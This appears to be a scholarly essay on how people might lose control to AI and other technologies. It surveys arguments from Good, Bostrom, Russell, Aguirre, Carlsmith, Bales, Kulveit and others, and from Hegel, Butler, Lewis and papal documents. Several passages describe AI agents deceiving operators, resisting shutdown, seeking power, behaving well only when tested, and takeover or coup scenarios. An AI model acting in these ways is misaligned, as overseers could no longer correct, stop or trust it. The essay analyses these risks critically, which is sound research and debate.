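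People who quote the passage often drop this proviso, as an article in Gizmodo points out. They also leave out Good's opening sentence, in which he says that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. He recommended building the machine even though he thought it needed controlling. The proviso is also partly circular, because people would have to rely on the machine's docility to learn how to keep it docile. A moderately docile machine might still help them build a more docile one, as long as its advice was honest.

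The intelligence explosion Good described may be self-limiting. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a stock example in this field. It could make more if it first switched on a stronger AI to gather resources, but the stronger AI would use everything it gathered to gather more and would give nothing back. The paperclip AI would then face the same control problem as the people who built it, and if it understood this, it would leave the stronger AI switched off. This argument fails if the first AI can solve the control problem, or if it can improve itself and keep its goal. It also assumes that the AI would be more prudent than the people who switched it on.

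### From Bostrom to *Control Inversion*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom quotes Good's passage and opens the book with his own servant story, in which some sparrows decide to find an owl chick and raise it to work for them. One suggests learning how to tame owls first, but most fly off to look for an egg, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. He calls a machine that far exceeds people in nearly every field a superintelligence, a term that has largely replaced Good's.

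Bostrom argued that we are unlikely to get a gentle machine by luck, as the sparrows might get a gentle owl, because some things, such as money, computing power and continued operation, help an agent pursue almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Russell describes the same mechanism in a machine with a fixed objective. Even without a survival instinct or a dislike of people, it would gather resources and defend itself against interference because both make success more likely.

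Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the machine's owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine first asks the owner, who knows whether the action is good and will stop a bad one, it gets +10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 6. The machine therefore does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off. A machine that was certain the action was worth +10 would gain nothing by asking, and if owners sometimes made mistakes, it would do better to ignore them. The scheme works as long as the machine stays uncertain and the owner is a reasonable judge.

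The physicist Anthony Aguirre doubts that any such scheme would be enough for superintelligence. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, says that meaningful human control has five requirements:

- People can understand what the system is doing.
- They can change its goals.
- They can set limits on its behaviour.
- They can overrule its decisions.
- They can shut it down in an emergency.

Aguirre's first requirement, that people understand the system, is hard to meet. Few patients can follow a surgeon's reasoning, yet they can refuse the operation. Being unable to overrule a system or shut it down is closer to loss of control in the strict sense, and a system might be impossible to understand but easy to stop. The list makes more sense if the requirements support each other, since people who do not understand a system may not know when to stop it.

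He gives three arguments that people could not meet the requirements. The first is that control is adversarial, so people would be competing against a system that is faster and better at strategy. This argument assumes that the system's goals conflict with its controls, and Russell hopes to avoid that conflict.

The second argument applies even to a system that shares its makers' aims. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. During the executive's eight-hour day, the staff work 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. Even without rebelling, they have to make most decisions before an answer can arrive, and the newsletter Import AI describes how the company would learn to work around the executive. But a computer can wait in a way that a company can't, so a developer could make an agent stop for approval before every important step,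 though this would make the agent much slower.

Aguirre's third argument is that nobody will want to make the machine wait for people, because companies and countries are racing each other, businesses save money by delegating, and anyone who waits risks falling behind. The second argument depends heavily on this one, which also explains the essay's title. Competitors build superintelligence to gain power, but Aguirre expects it to absorb their power, so that winning the race determines only who releases it. He grants that people might build a controllable superintelligence slowly, using systems with mathematical proofs of how they behave, if they nearly reversed current priorities. He therefore claims only that nobody is on course to achieve control, not that it is impossible in principle.

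### The argument in five steps

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, reduce the case for worrying about escape to three premises. People have strong incentives to build powerful agents, perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfect ones, and some of the imperfect ones will deliberately seek power over humans. With two more steps made explicit, the argument runs as follows:

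1. Capable agents are useful, so people will build them.
2. Agents are more useful when people let them choose their own steps and give them access to money, tools and computers.
3. Developers cannot ensure that every agent pursues what they intend, and they will release some that do not.
4. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so some of these agents will try to gain both.
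5. Some will be capable enough to succeed, and people will then be unable to correct, stop or recall them.

The first premise is no longer in serious doubt. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists agents that do market research, create product prototypes, buy household goods and arrange travel. It also supports the second premise by observing that programmers are "beginning to cede authority" to agents. But people can decide how far to go. Aguirre's earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), recommends powerful tools that never combine high autonomy, broad ability and superhuman intelligence, and Mitchell and colleagues would stop short of full autonomy. Still, competition makes it hard to resist the temptation that the second premise describes.

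The third premise is about misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Some misalignment is almost certain, since even human employees are never perfectly controlled. But the argument requires errors that are serious enough to matter and that developers' tests fail to detect. Developers might instil a minimum of respect for people even if they get much else wrong. Training might also produce firm rules against harming anyone, much as many people will not steal even for a good cause. Some agents have already deceived their operators or resisted shutdown in tests, which is some evidence for the premise, but the tests do not establish how common or lasting such behaviour is.

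The fourth premise depends heavily on the scope of an agent's goal. An agent that must advise on one share purchase within the next minute has little use for a bigger budget, whereas one that must make as much money as possible, with no time limit, can always use more. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an agent might come to pursue power as a goal in itself, as well as a means, if gaining power keeps coinciding with reward during training.

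Seeking power is different from trying to take over. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* concerns agents that choose takeover rationally, and points out that such an agent must see a realistic chance of success and prefer the attempt to whatever it could get peacefully. Safeguards can therefore work without changing the agent's goal, by making an attempt too risky to be worthwhile.

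The fifth premise has the least direct evidence because it is about systems more capable than any that people have tested. Such systems might outnumber people, outperform them at strategy, and already run much of the economy and the armed forces because people had given them those roles. But people would have AI systems of their own, which would narrow the gap even if they were weaker. An AI that acted against people too early could also lose everything.

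Because every premise has to hold, doubt about any one of them lowers the probability that the whole argument does. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) assigned probabilities to the six premises of a similar argument. He gave 65% to people being able to build the relevant systems by 2070, 80% to their having strong incentives to do so, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. The last three steps, from some systems seeking power to a permanent catastrophe, got 65%, 40% and 95%. The product is about 5%, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Progress since then has made the first two premises look close to certain, and setting only those to 100% gives about 10%. These figures are one philosopher's judgments, not measurements, but they show that most of the remaining disagreement is about goals and about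 whether people could stop an agent in time.

### Whether people lose what AI gains

The argument also assumes that power for AI means less power for people. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, supposes that AI systems gain great power and asks whether people would then lose it. He distinguishes power-to, the ability to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. People lose something when someone has illegitimate power over them, but a gain in power-to does not necessarily come at anyone's expense. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the cured patients can do more too.

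Instrumental convergence concerns "power to", meaning the ability to achieve a goal. Money and technology increase that ability, and the reasoning doesn't involve ruling anyone. So the step from "AI will gain power" to "humans will lose it" is invalid as it stands, because it shifts from this sense of "power" to power over others.

Bales then looks for ways to repair the argument. An AI might want power over people so that it could use their labour or keep them from interfering. This requires what he calls a Goldilocks zone, in which the AI is strong enough to dominate people but not so strong that it could do the work better itself and would have nothing to fear from them. If AI improves gradually, it will probably pass through any such zone, but the zone may not exist, because any system strong enough to rule people may also be strong enough to ignore them. Force must also work better than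 trade, and among nations it often does not, since war harms even the winner.

The other way to repair the argument does not depend on a Goldilocks zone. An AI could take so much land, energy or material that too little is left for people, even if they were neither useful nor a threat to it. Bales quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, who says people are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else." This outcome requires a goal so broad that more resources would always help the AI achieve it. Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such goals.

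People could also lose different things. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. In incapacitation, they can no longer build decent lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity no longer has a say in where civilisation goes. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Those people might live well, but they would have no influence over most of what happened. Bales admits that it is disputable whether this would count as a loss of power.

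Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect the loss to be more direct. Some kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum. People would also use their power to disable a misaligned AI, which would give it a reason to disempower them first. This is a good reply to the view that AI and people could both gain without conflict. But the argument depends on the threat that people pose, so Bales's limits apply. People must still be dangerous enough to be worth disarming, and disarming them must be better for the AI than making a deal.

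Deals and truces are common in nature, even between very unequal parties. Ethiopian wolves could easily take the young of gelada monkeys, but the monkeys let them hunt rodents in their midst, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, but they mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. A stronger agent can destroy others more easily, but it can also avoid or cooperate with them more easily, so strength alone does not determine which it will choose. An AI could also talk to the people it wanted to hire, whereas people who might want ants to work in narrow pipes cannot talk to them.

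This is a fair objection to treating takeover as the default, but counting peaceful relationships exaggerates how safe the weaker party is, because the count leaves out species that people have wiped out. People have harmed many rainforest animals without any hostility towards them, simply because they wanted the land. The weaker party can also stop being useful. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 because engines took over their work.

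Whether an AI would choose force over coexistence depends on its chance of success and how much it values a peaceful share of the world. Suppose it values complete control at 100, being shut down at 0, and a peaceful share at 60. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If its goal demands so much that the peaceful share is worth only 1, a chance above 1% is enough. Bales reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. He finds the case for human disempowerment fairly strong if one accepts the assumptions of Bostrom and Yudkowsky that AI systems will be very capable and pursue unlimited goals, and much weaker otherwise. He thinks the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

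### Organisms that multiply and agents that plan

Carlsmith calls the decision to create agents much more intelligent than people "playing with fire", and says the same caution would apply to new biological agents. He says chimpanzees should be careful about building humans, if they had the choice. The biological agents in his comparison can think, like Frankenstein's creature. Chargaff's bacterium resembles an artificial agent in fewer ways, because it cannot think.

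| | An organism that multiplies | An agent that plans |
|---|---|---|
| Why it spreads | Cells that survive leave descendants | More copies or resources may help it reach its goal |
| What it needs | Food and tolerable conditions | Computers, electricity and access |
| How it gets past an obstacle | Chance mutations, over many generations | It could foresee the obstacle and prepare for it |
| How people can correct it | By killing the cells or removing the niche | By updating every copy they still control |

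Engineered bacteria and artificial agents can both pass a mistake on to every copy of themselves, and both are easiest to stop early. Both also need a suitable environment, which for an agent is a network of machines that people own and power. This gives people a means of controlling agents that they lack with bacteria in the soil. But an agent could rent a server or persuade someone to keep it running, which a bacterium cannot do.

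Software can become impossible to recall even if it plans nothing. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes the file containing them, anyone can copy it, and the developer cannot get the copies back. This is the closest match to Chargaff's point, although the file does not copy itself and does nothing until someone runs it.

An agent's ability to plan matters most when judging how much a clean safety record shows. If a bacterium has caused no harm in 1,000 independent trials, one can be 95% confident that it would cause harm in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. It may still behave differently in new conditions, but it cannot tell a trial from a release. An agent that could tell the difference, and whose goal gave it a reason to pass, might behave perfectly in all 1,000 trials and differently afterwards. Geneticists could reasonably relax their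 rules as years passed without incident, but developers of capable agents also need to know how their systems behave when they do not suspect a test.

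## The view that makers lose mastery through dependence

People who come to depend on a technology can lose power to it even if it never escapes or disobeys. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the technology wanting anything.

### The lord who needs his bondsman

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave the best-known account of a master weakened by good service. In *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807, also translated as *The Phenomenology of Mind*), he argues that a self-conscious being exists as such "only by being acknowledged" by another. Two such beings fight for acknowledgement. If one kills the other, the survivor has nobody to acknowledge him. If one surrenders from fear of death, he becomes the bondsman and the winner becomes his lord, who now has both acknowledgement and someone to work for him.

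*What’s Wrong with the Master?* (2025) sets out the usual reading before criticising it. On this reading, the lord's victory fails in two ways. The bondsman acknowledges him, but the lord does not regard the bondsman as an equal, so the acknowledgement is worth little to him. He also wanted complete independence, yet he relies on the bondsman to prepare everything he consumes. The bondsman, meanwhile, learns from working on the world directly.

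Only the point about work applies easily to machines, since people don't buy machines to be respected by them. Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer, thought that real slave owners also wanted "not recognition but work" from their slaves.

It is less clear that a master loses mastery by relying on someone else's work. *What's Wrong with the Master?* points out that a man who kicks a stranger's bicycle depends on the stranger for a bicycle to kick, but this hardly reduces his power. A lord who eats what his bondsman grows depends on him more seriously, but he may be able to farm and prefer not to. The philosopher Allen Wood adds that command over other people's labour increases a master's freedom in the ordinary sense, because he can do more of what he wants. Dependence therefore reduces a master's power only if he could no longer manage alone, or could do so only with ruinous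 losses. Anyone who claims that people are losing mastery to their machines has to show that this condition holds.

### Tending the machines

In a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler argued that people would lose mastery over machines by depending on them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes how he applied Darwin's new theory to machines and predicted that people would become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. Butler thought people's subjection had already begun, as more of them spent their lives tending machines. "Day by day we are becoming more subservient to them," he wrote. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and wrote that any objection that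 this was impossible would itself prove "that the mischief is already done".

Butler's test is clever but too easy to fail. People could not give up farming either, and few would conclude that wheat is their master. Butler also had to explain why people would keep serving machines against their own interests. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), an imaginary professor blames the market. He argues that people put enormous labour into "making machines breed better and better" because each improvement pays, and that machines benefit from this preference for material gain. He fears that human bodies will waste away as machines do more for them. His countrymen are convinced and destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

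E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, imagined people who had waited too long to end their dependence on machines. In his story "The Machine Stops" (1909), they live underground while a global Machine meets all their bodily needs. When the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down, they die because they can no longer fix the Machine or live without it, not because any machine has rebelled.

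The French sociologist Jacques Ellul doubted that people really choose which methods to adopt. In *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954), he used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt for its efficiency, such as a production line or a way of managing staff. Once everyone judges methods by efficiency alone, they can identify the best one by measurement, and those who prefer another fall behind.

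Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, developed this view in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that a technology works only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit it. A car needs roads, fuel and mechanics, and once a town has spread out along the roads, people need cars to get to work. Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to fit the means they have. A school that introduces tests to check what pupils have learned may end up teaching whatever the tests can measure.

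Ellul overstated his case, because some communities refuse efficient methods. Amish congregations in the United States have decided for generations which machines to allow. But they live in a country whose army and hospitals use modern equipment, so they avoid some of the consequences of refusing it. A country with armed rivals would find it harder to refuse such methods.

In *The tragedy of the master* (2015), the philosopher Coeckelbergh returned to Hegel to answer warnings that robots will enslave people. He argued that the main problem is that people remain masters, who become vulnerable, alienated and "automated" by delegating their dealings with the material world. The degree of this effect depends on how a machine is used. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot still performs much of the action, whereas one who leaves the operation to the robot does not. Repairing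 a machine counts as work on the material world in Coeckelbergh's sense, but supervising it does not, and the repairer keeps practical knowledge that the supervisor lacks. He then questioned the whole vocabulary of masters and slaves.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most detailed version of this view for AI is *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI improves slowly, no system seeks power, and each one does what its users ask. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could remove this need for people, which has always existed, so it is easy to overlook how much it protects them.

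A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because someone wants her work. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and around 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, workers moved to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work. Wages would then disappear, and people would lose most of their say in what the economy produces. People may also stop training for a job well before AI can do it, because they expect that it soon will, which would make the switch to AI more necessary.

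The loss could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

A culture's ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on. Some harmful ones spread anyway, but those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on much of a culture. As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company.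 This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another. But Sydney spread largely because it fascinated people, so it does not show that a culture could flourish without them.

Governments have had to educate and listen to their citizens because they needed skilled workers, taxes and willing soldiers. Political scientists call countries that live on income such as oil revenue "rentier states", and the governments of these countries can be less responsive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect everywhere. Automated police and armies would also remove an older safeguard, the ability of soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd. A small group might use such forces to seize power, but even without a coup, elections could continue while governments had less and less reason to care about the results.

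Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence over one social system can worsen the loss in others. Voters might restrain companies, and public opinion might restrain governments, but influence between these systems can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money to sway both government policy and public attitudes. Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

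*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event. It therefore recommends dealing with much of the risk downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. This is the most obvious remedy, and people who have lost their wages would need such help, but relying on it would give the state more power over them unless they kept some independent power over the state.

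### Two firms that drop human review

Kulveit and colleagues, like Aguirre, expect competition to make firms give up close human oversight. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could happen and why it might be hard to undo.

Two firms use AI to decide insurance claims, and both employ people to review the decisions. Each makes a profit of 10 million a year. If one firm drops its reviewers, it can cut its prices and take customers from the other. If both drop them, neither gains customers, most of the savings go into lower prices, and some expensive mistakes get through.

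| Yearly profit, in millions | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 14 |
| A drops review | A 14, B 4 | A 8, B 8 |

Whatever the other does, each firm earns 4 million more by dropping review. Both therefore drop it, and each ends up with 8 million instead of 10 million. Neither can restore review alone, because its profit would fall to 4 million, but they could restore it together if a law or contract bound them both. If rehiring the reviewers costs each firm 3 million in the first year, the extra 2 million a year covers that in eighteen months.

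After ten years, the old reviewers have retired or changed careers, and nobody has trained new ones. Rebuilding a review department now costs each firm 30 million, which would take fifteen years to earn back, so the firms no longer want even a binding agreement. The government could still order them to restore review. But if they need 400 reviewers between them and only 40 qualified people remain, they could not comply properly for years. In the meantime, they would probably hire people to sign off on decisions without being able to assess them.

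Courts could prevent this trap within one country by making firms pay for their mistakes. If a firm without reviewers had to pay more than 4 million a year in extra damages, each firm would do better to keep its reviewers, whatever the other did. A foreign competitor that did not face those courts could still undercut both firms, which is one reason why Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps without international coordination.

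The example also assumes that human review is worth having. If the AI made fewer mistakes without it, the firms might be right to drop the review, but they would lose their means of checking whether that remained true.

### Whether people could take their power back

People have escaped from deep dependence on a technology before. Most of the world's cars once ran on leaded petrol, but governments phased it out, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Drivers could keep driving because refiners could make unleaded petrol. The substitute for AI judgement is human judgement, which may no longer be available if nobody has practised it. A society could keep some people in practice, much as countries train soldiers they hope never to need. This would cost money every year with little visible benefit, and firms under competitive pressure would be tempted to cut it.

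Another objection is that people would still own the machines. Shareholders can receive a company's profits and vote on who runs it without working there. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who answers that ownership does not preserve power when an economy changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

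If, for example, a family's wealth grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 30%, then after ten years the family is 63% richer, but its share of the economy has fallen to about 12% of what it was. People can avoid this relative disempowerment if their investments grow as fast as the AI companies do. The aristocrats lost their power to other people, so their decline does not show that power would pass to machines. People who own almost nothing get the least protection from ownership and would have to rely on their votes.

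There is some reason to think votes would still count. Pensioners no longer do paid work or serve in armies, but governments in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income that does not come from citizens' work. Neither case quite matches what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, because pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and Norway still needs its citizens' labour and taxes. But the cases do show that states also serve people for reasons other than needing them, so the loss of that need would not be enough to disempower people.

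People might also notice what was happening and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It observes that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. A crisis partway through could break that pattern. Mass unemployment, for example, might provoke a backlash while people could still strike and vote.

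Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI companies would by then have more money with which to influence politics and public opinion, and that the warning might come late. In a simplified model they present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only later, though before machines can do everything. Workers would have little reason to protest while their pay was rising. This is plausible, but the warning could come earlier under other assumptions, and some people object to a technology before it affects their wages. The case for gradual disempowerment is therefore stronger as an account of the pressures on people than as a prediction that they will give in.

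### Papal warnings from 1979 to 2026

Catholic leaders have expressed a similar worry for decades, with more attention to what happens to people's characters and desires. In section 15 of his first encyclical, *Redemptor Hominis* (1979), John Paul II described modern man as "under threat from what he produces" and afraid that it can "radically turn against himself", in the Vatican's English text. He wrote that people fear only part of what they make, the part that contains a special share of their genius. He was worried about more than dependence, since he also wrote of an "unimaginable self-destruction".

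In section 16, John Paul II wrote that man must not become "the slave of production, the slave of his own products". This section is closer to Butler. He warned that people's dominion over things keeps growing, but that they may lose "the essential threads" of it and be manipulated by the production system and the media, often without noticing. In 1987 the Vatican's instruction *Donum Vitae* applied the idea of domination by technology to in vitro fertilisation.

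Two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a document on AI, in January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis. It repeats almost word for word John Paul II's question whether man "is becoming truly better" through progress. It warns that as AI learns more independently, people's ability to keep it serving human purposes "may effectively diminish". It also warns against becoming "overly dependent" on AI when making decisions, and objects that AI often makes workers adapt to the speed of machines, when machines should support workers.

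The departments also write that humanity "becomes enslaved to its own work". They are writing about idolatry, and mean that people who turn to AI as a substitute for God are really worshipping themselves, though out of context the phrase sounds like a prediction that machines will rule. A quotation from the French writer Georges Bernanos is closer to the fear of dependence. He thought the danger lay in the growing number of people "accustomed from their childhood to desire only what machines can give." This takes Winner's reverse adaptation a step further, since people who want only what machines provide will not feel that they have lost anything.

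Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. According to Catholic World Report's *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), the new encyclical develops the Church's social teaching for the age of AI and treats new questions about dignity, labour and the common good as part of the tradition that *Rerum Novarum* began.

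The Catholic view differs most from that of Kulveit and colleagues in its concern with labour. They worry about the loss of work mainly because work gives people money and influence, so a secure income and a secure vote would meet much of their concern. In *Antiqua et nova*, work is also "part of the meaning of life on this earth", so people who lost it would be worse off even if they kept their money and votes.

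## The view that some people gain power over others

A clerk who loses a job to a computer program loses it because an employer decided to buy the program. People own the technology, decide what it does and profit from it. On this view, saying that technology has taken over, or calling it the master, obscures their role.

### Lewis on power over nature

In *The Abolition of Man* (1944), the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis asked what people mean by "Man's power over Nature", using the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive as examples. People who make or sell such things can withhold them from others, so only some people hold the power. They can also use aeroplanes to bomb the others and radio to spread propaganda among them. Contraceptives give the living power over later generations, since they can prevent people from being born or, through selective breeding, choose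 what those people are like. Lewis concluded that power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument."

Lewis thought that technology always and essentially gives some people power over others, which goes too far. A seller's power to refuse buyers is great when there are no other sellers but slight when there are many, so much depends on who owns what. Lewis granted that public ownership of factories and public control of research could change the situation. But he thought that without a world state, one nation would still have power over others, and that within any state the government would have power over the people.

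Lewis also argued that each generation shapes the world its successors live in and limits its predecessors' power by changing what they left and rebelling against their traditions. That balance would end if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Even if the later generations owned wonderful machines, their ancestors would already have settled how their descendants would use them. In a note to its discussion of human nature, the President's Commission reprinted this passage, including Lewis's forecast that a few hundred people would rule billions.

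However, the commissioners noted that later generations might use more advanced technology to replace the traits they had inherited. Lewis's argument therefore works only if the earlier generation controls what its descendants want, so that they never wish to undo its choices. A genetic change that prevents a disease does not give anyone this control. The commissioners also noted that indoctrination and mass education can already change people's values, but they thought a heritable change should probably count as significantly different.

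Lewis did not think the few hundred rulers would be free either. They would have put themselves above traditional morality in order to design other people's values, so they would have only their own impulses to guide them. Since impulses come from nature, the nature they had supposedly conquered would then rule everyone. This step depends on his belief that people cannot build values outside the moral tradition. The rest of the argument does not depend on that belief, because rulers with ordinary morals could still have too much power.

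### Who decides about gene splicing

The President's Commission asked who should decide which genetic research to pursue and which uses to promote. People seldom ask this about medical technology, and leave the decisions to researchers and doctors, who work within limits set by funding bodies, malpractice law and regulators. The commissioners thought this arrangement unsuitable for gene splicing, whose uses might extend far beyond treating disease. They considered the question of whether some groups would bear an unfair share of the risk to be moral rather than scientific.

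The commissioners also wanted experts to be free of serious conflicts of interest, which was becoming harder to ensure. Industry was giving universities about $200 million a year for research, only about 4% of what the government gave, but the proportion was growing. Investors had also formed about 200 new genetic engineering ventures in a decade. A graduate student's laboratory work could quickly become a very profitable product, so companies had reason to keep secret what universities would normally publish.

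AI companies are in a much stronger position than the gene-splicing firms were in 1982. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* observes that AI companies own and control the enormous resources needed to build ever larger systems. Their laboratories also dominate the main research conferences, which helps the companies steer the field towards work that suits the industry.

Ted Howard and Jeremy Rifkin had warned in *Who Should Play God?* (1977) that corporations would use patents and trade secrets to control access to genetic engineering. The President's Commission replied in a footnote that the greatest abuses of genetics had involved decisions by governments. This is true, and the Nazis' use of eugenics is the worst example. But it does not answer Howard and Rifkin, because it does not show that a private monopoly would be safe. Lewis's argument applies to corporations as well as governments.

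The commissioners took some comfort in knowing that rulers had been able to breed people selectively for centuries and had rarely tried. Forcing a whole population to mate according to a plan takes enormous repressive power over a long period. But they observed that gene splicing might tempt a dictator more, because scientists could quickly make major changes to a small group in a private laboratory. They did not develop the point, but the need for many helpers protects people from their rulers. An abuse that requires thousands of helpers for decades is hard to carry out, and a technology that reduces their number makes it easier.

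People other than dictators can also use technology to gain power over others. In another of the Commission's examples, workers handle dangerous chemicals, and their employer has their genes altered to make them resistant instead of removing the danger. The technology would work as the employer intended, at the workers' expense.

### Describing a technology as an agent

In 1974, scientists voluntarily paused some gene-splicing experiments after the biochemist Paul Berg and ten others published an appeal. In 2015, 18 scientists and bioethicists published an editorial about CRISPR-Cas9, a newer tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. They called for open discussion and strong discouragement of heritable changes in humans. Journalists compared the two appeals. Ceccarelli (2018), in *CRISPR as agent*, analysed the metaphors in both and in statements from the conferences that followed. She found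 that the newer texts portray the technology as an autonomous agent, which subtly suggests that its development is inevitable.

Ceccarelli states her conclusion in the title of a BioMed Central blog post, *Conceiving of technologies as autonomous agents takes responsibility away from the people*. She begins with news reports predicting that CRISPR will alter the genetic destiny of our species, a prediction that leaves out the people who would do the altering. Her analysis cannot show that this wording made any scientist behave less responsibly, and the 2015 editorial called for restraint despite its metaphors. Still, talk of inevitability makes restraint seem pointless. The President's Commission had argued similarly that a ban would only send researchers abroad.

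Describing CRISPR as an agent is a mistake, because it does not choose its targets. The same habit is harder to correct with AI systems, because the description is partly accurate. In Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), the result of a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman warn that vague claims about machine autonomy can make the people involved seem less responsible than they are. A military drone that can land itself on an aircraft carrier does not necessarily choose whom to attack, and someone may still have to watch over its landing in bad conditions.

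In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar view to AI as a whole. They reject the idea that AI will determine its own future. They expect its most important harms, such as mass surveillance, inequality and the concentration of power, to come from "people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests". They regard catastrophic misalignment as much more speculative. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job.

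Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control depends on people with AI tools remaining about as capable as AI alone in most fields. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction has narrowly held so far. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025. If the bots become clearly better, people may do best to accept their forecasts, just as a chess player paired with a computer does best to accept its moves.

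*AI Is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that gradual effects would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. That is correct, but much of the argument about power still holds. An owner can misuse either a normal or an extraordinary technology, and a more capable AI gives its owner more power for as long as the owner controls it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see that the remedies conflict. Governments might guard against an uncontrollable superintelligence by restricting advanced AI to a few closely supervised organisations. That would give those organisations the kind of power that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rather make powerful AI widely available. But a developer who publishes a model's weights to prevent a monopoly cannot recall them. Their essay leaves out military AI, where a monopoly could be most dangerous.

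### Obedient AI and the seizure of power

A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government working, and any of them can refuse or warn others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI able to do these people's jobs would remove the need for their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose the same leverage gradually, without anyone planning it, whereas in a coup someone would exploit the loss deliberately and perhaps quickly.

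The need for helpers protects people, because any helper might expose a plot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot requires 1,000 participants and each independently has a 1% chance of warning the authorities. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot requires only 20 people, that chance rises to about 82%. Real conspirators influence each other, so the figures would differ, but fewer helpers would still mean fewer chances of exposure. Copies of an AI model do not offer the same protection, because they have the same training and will probably all comply or all refuse.

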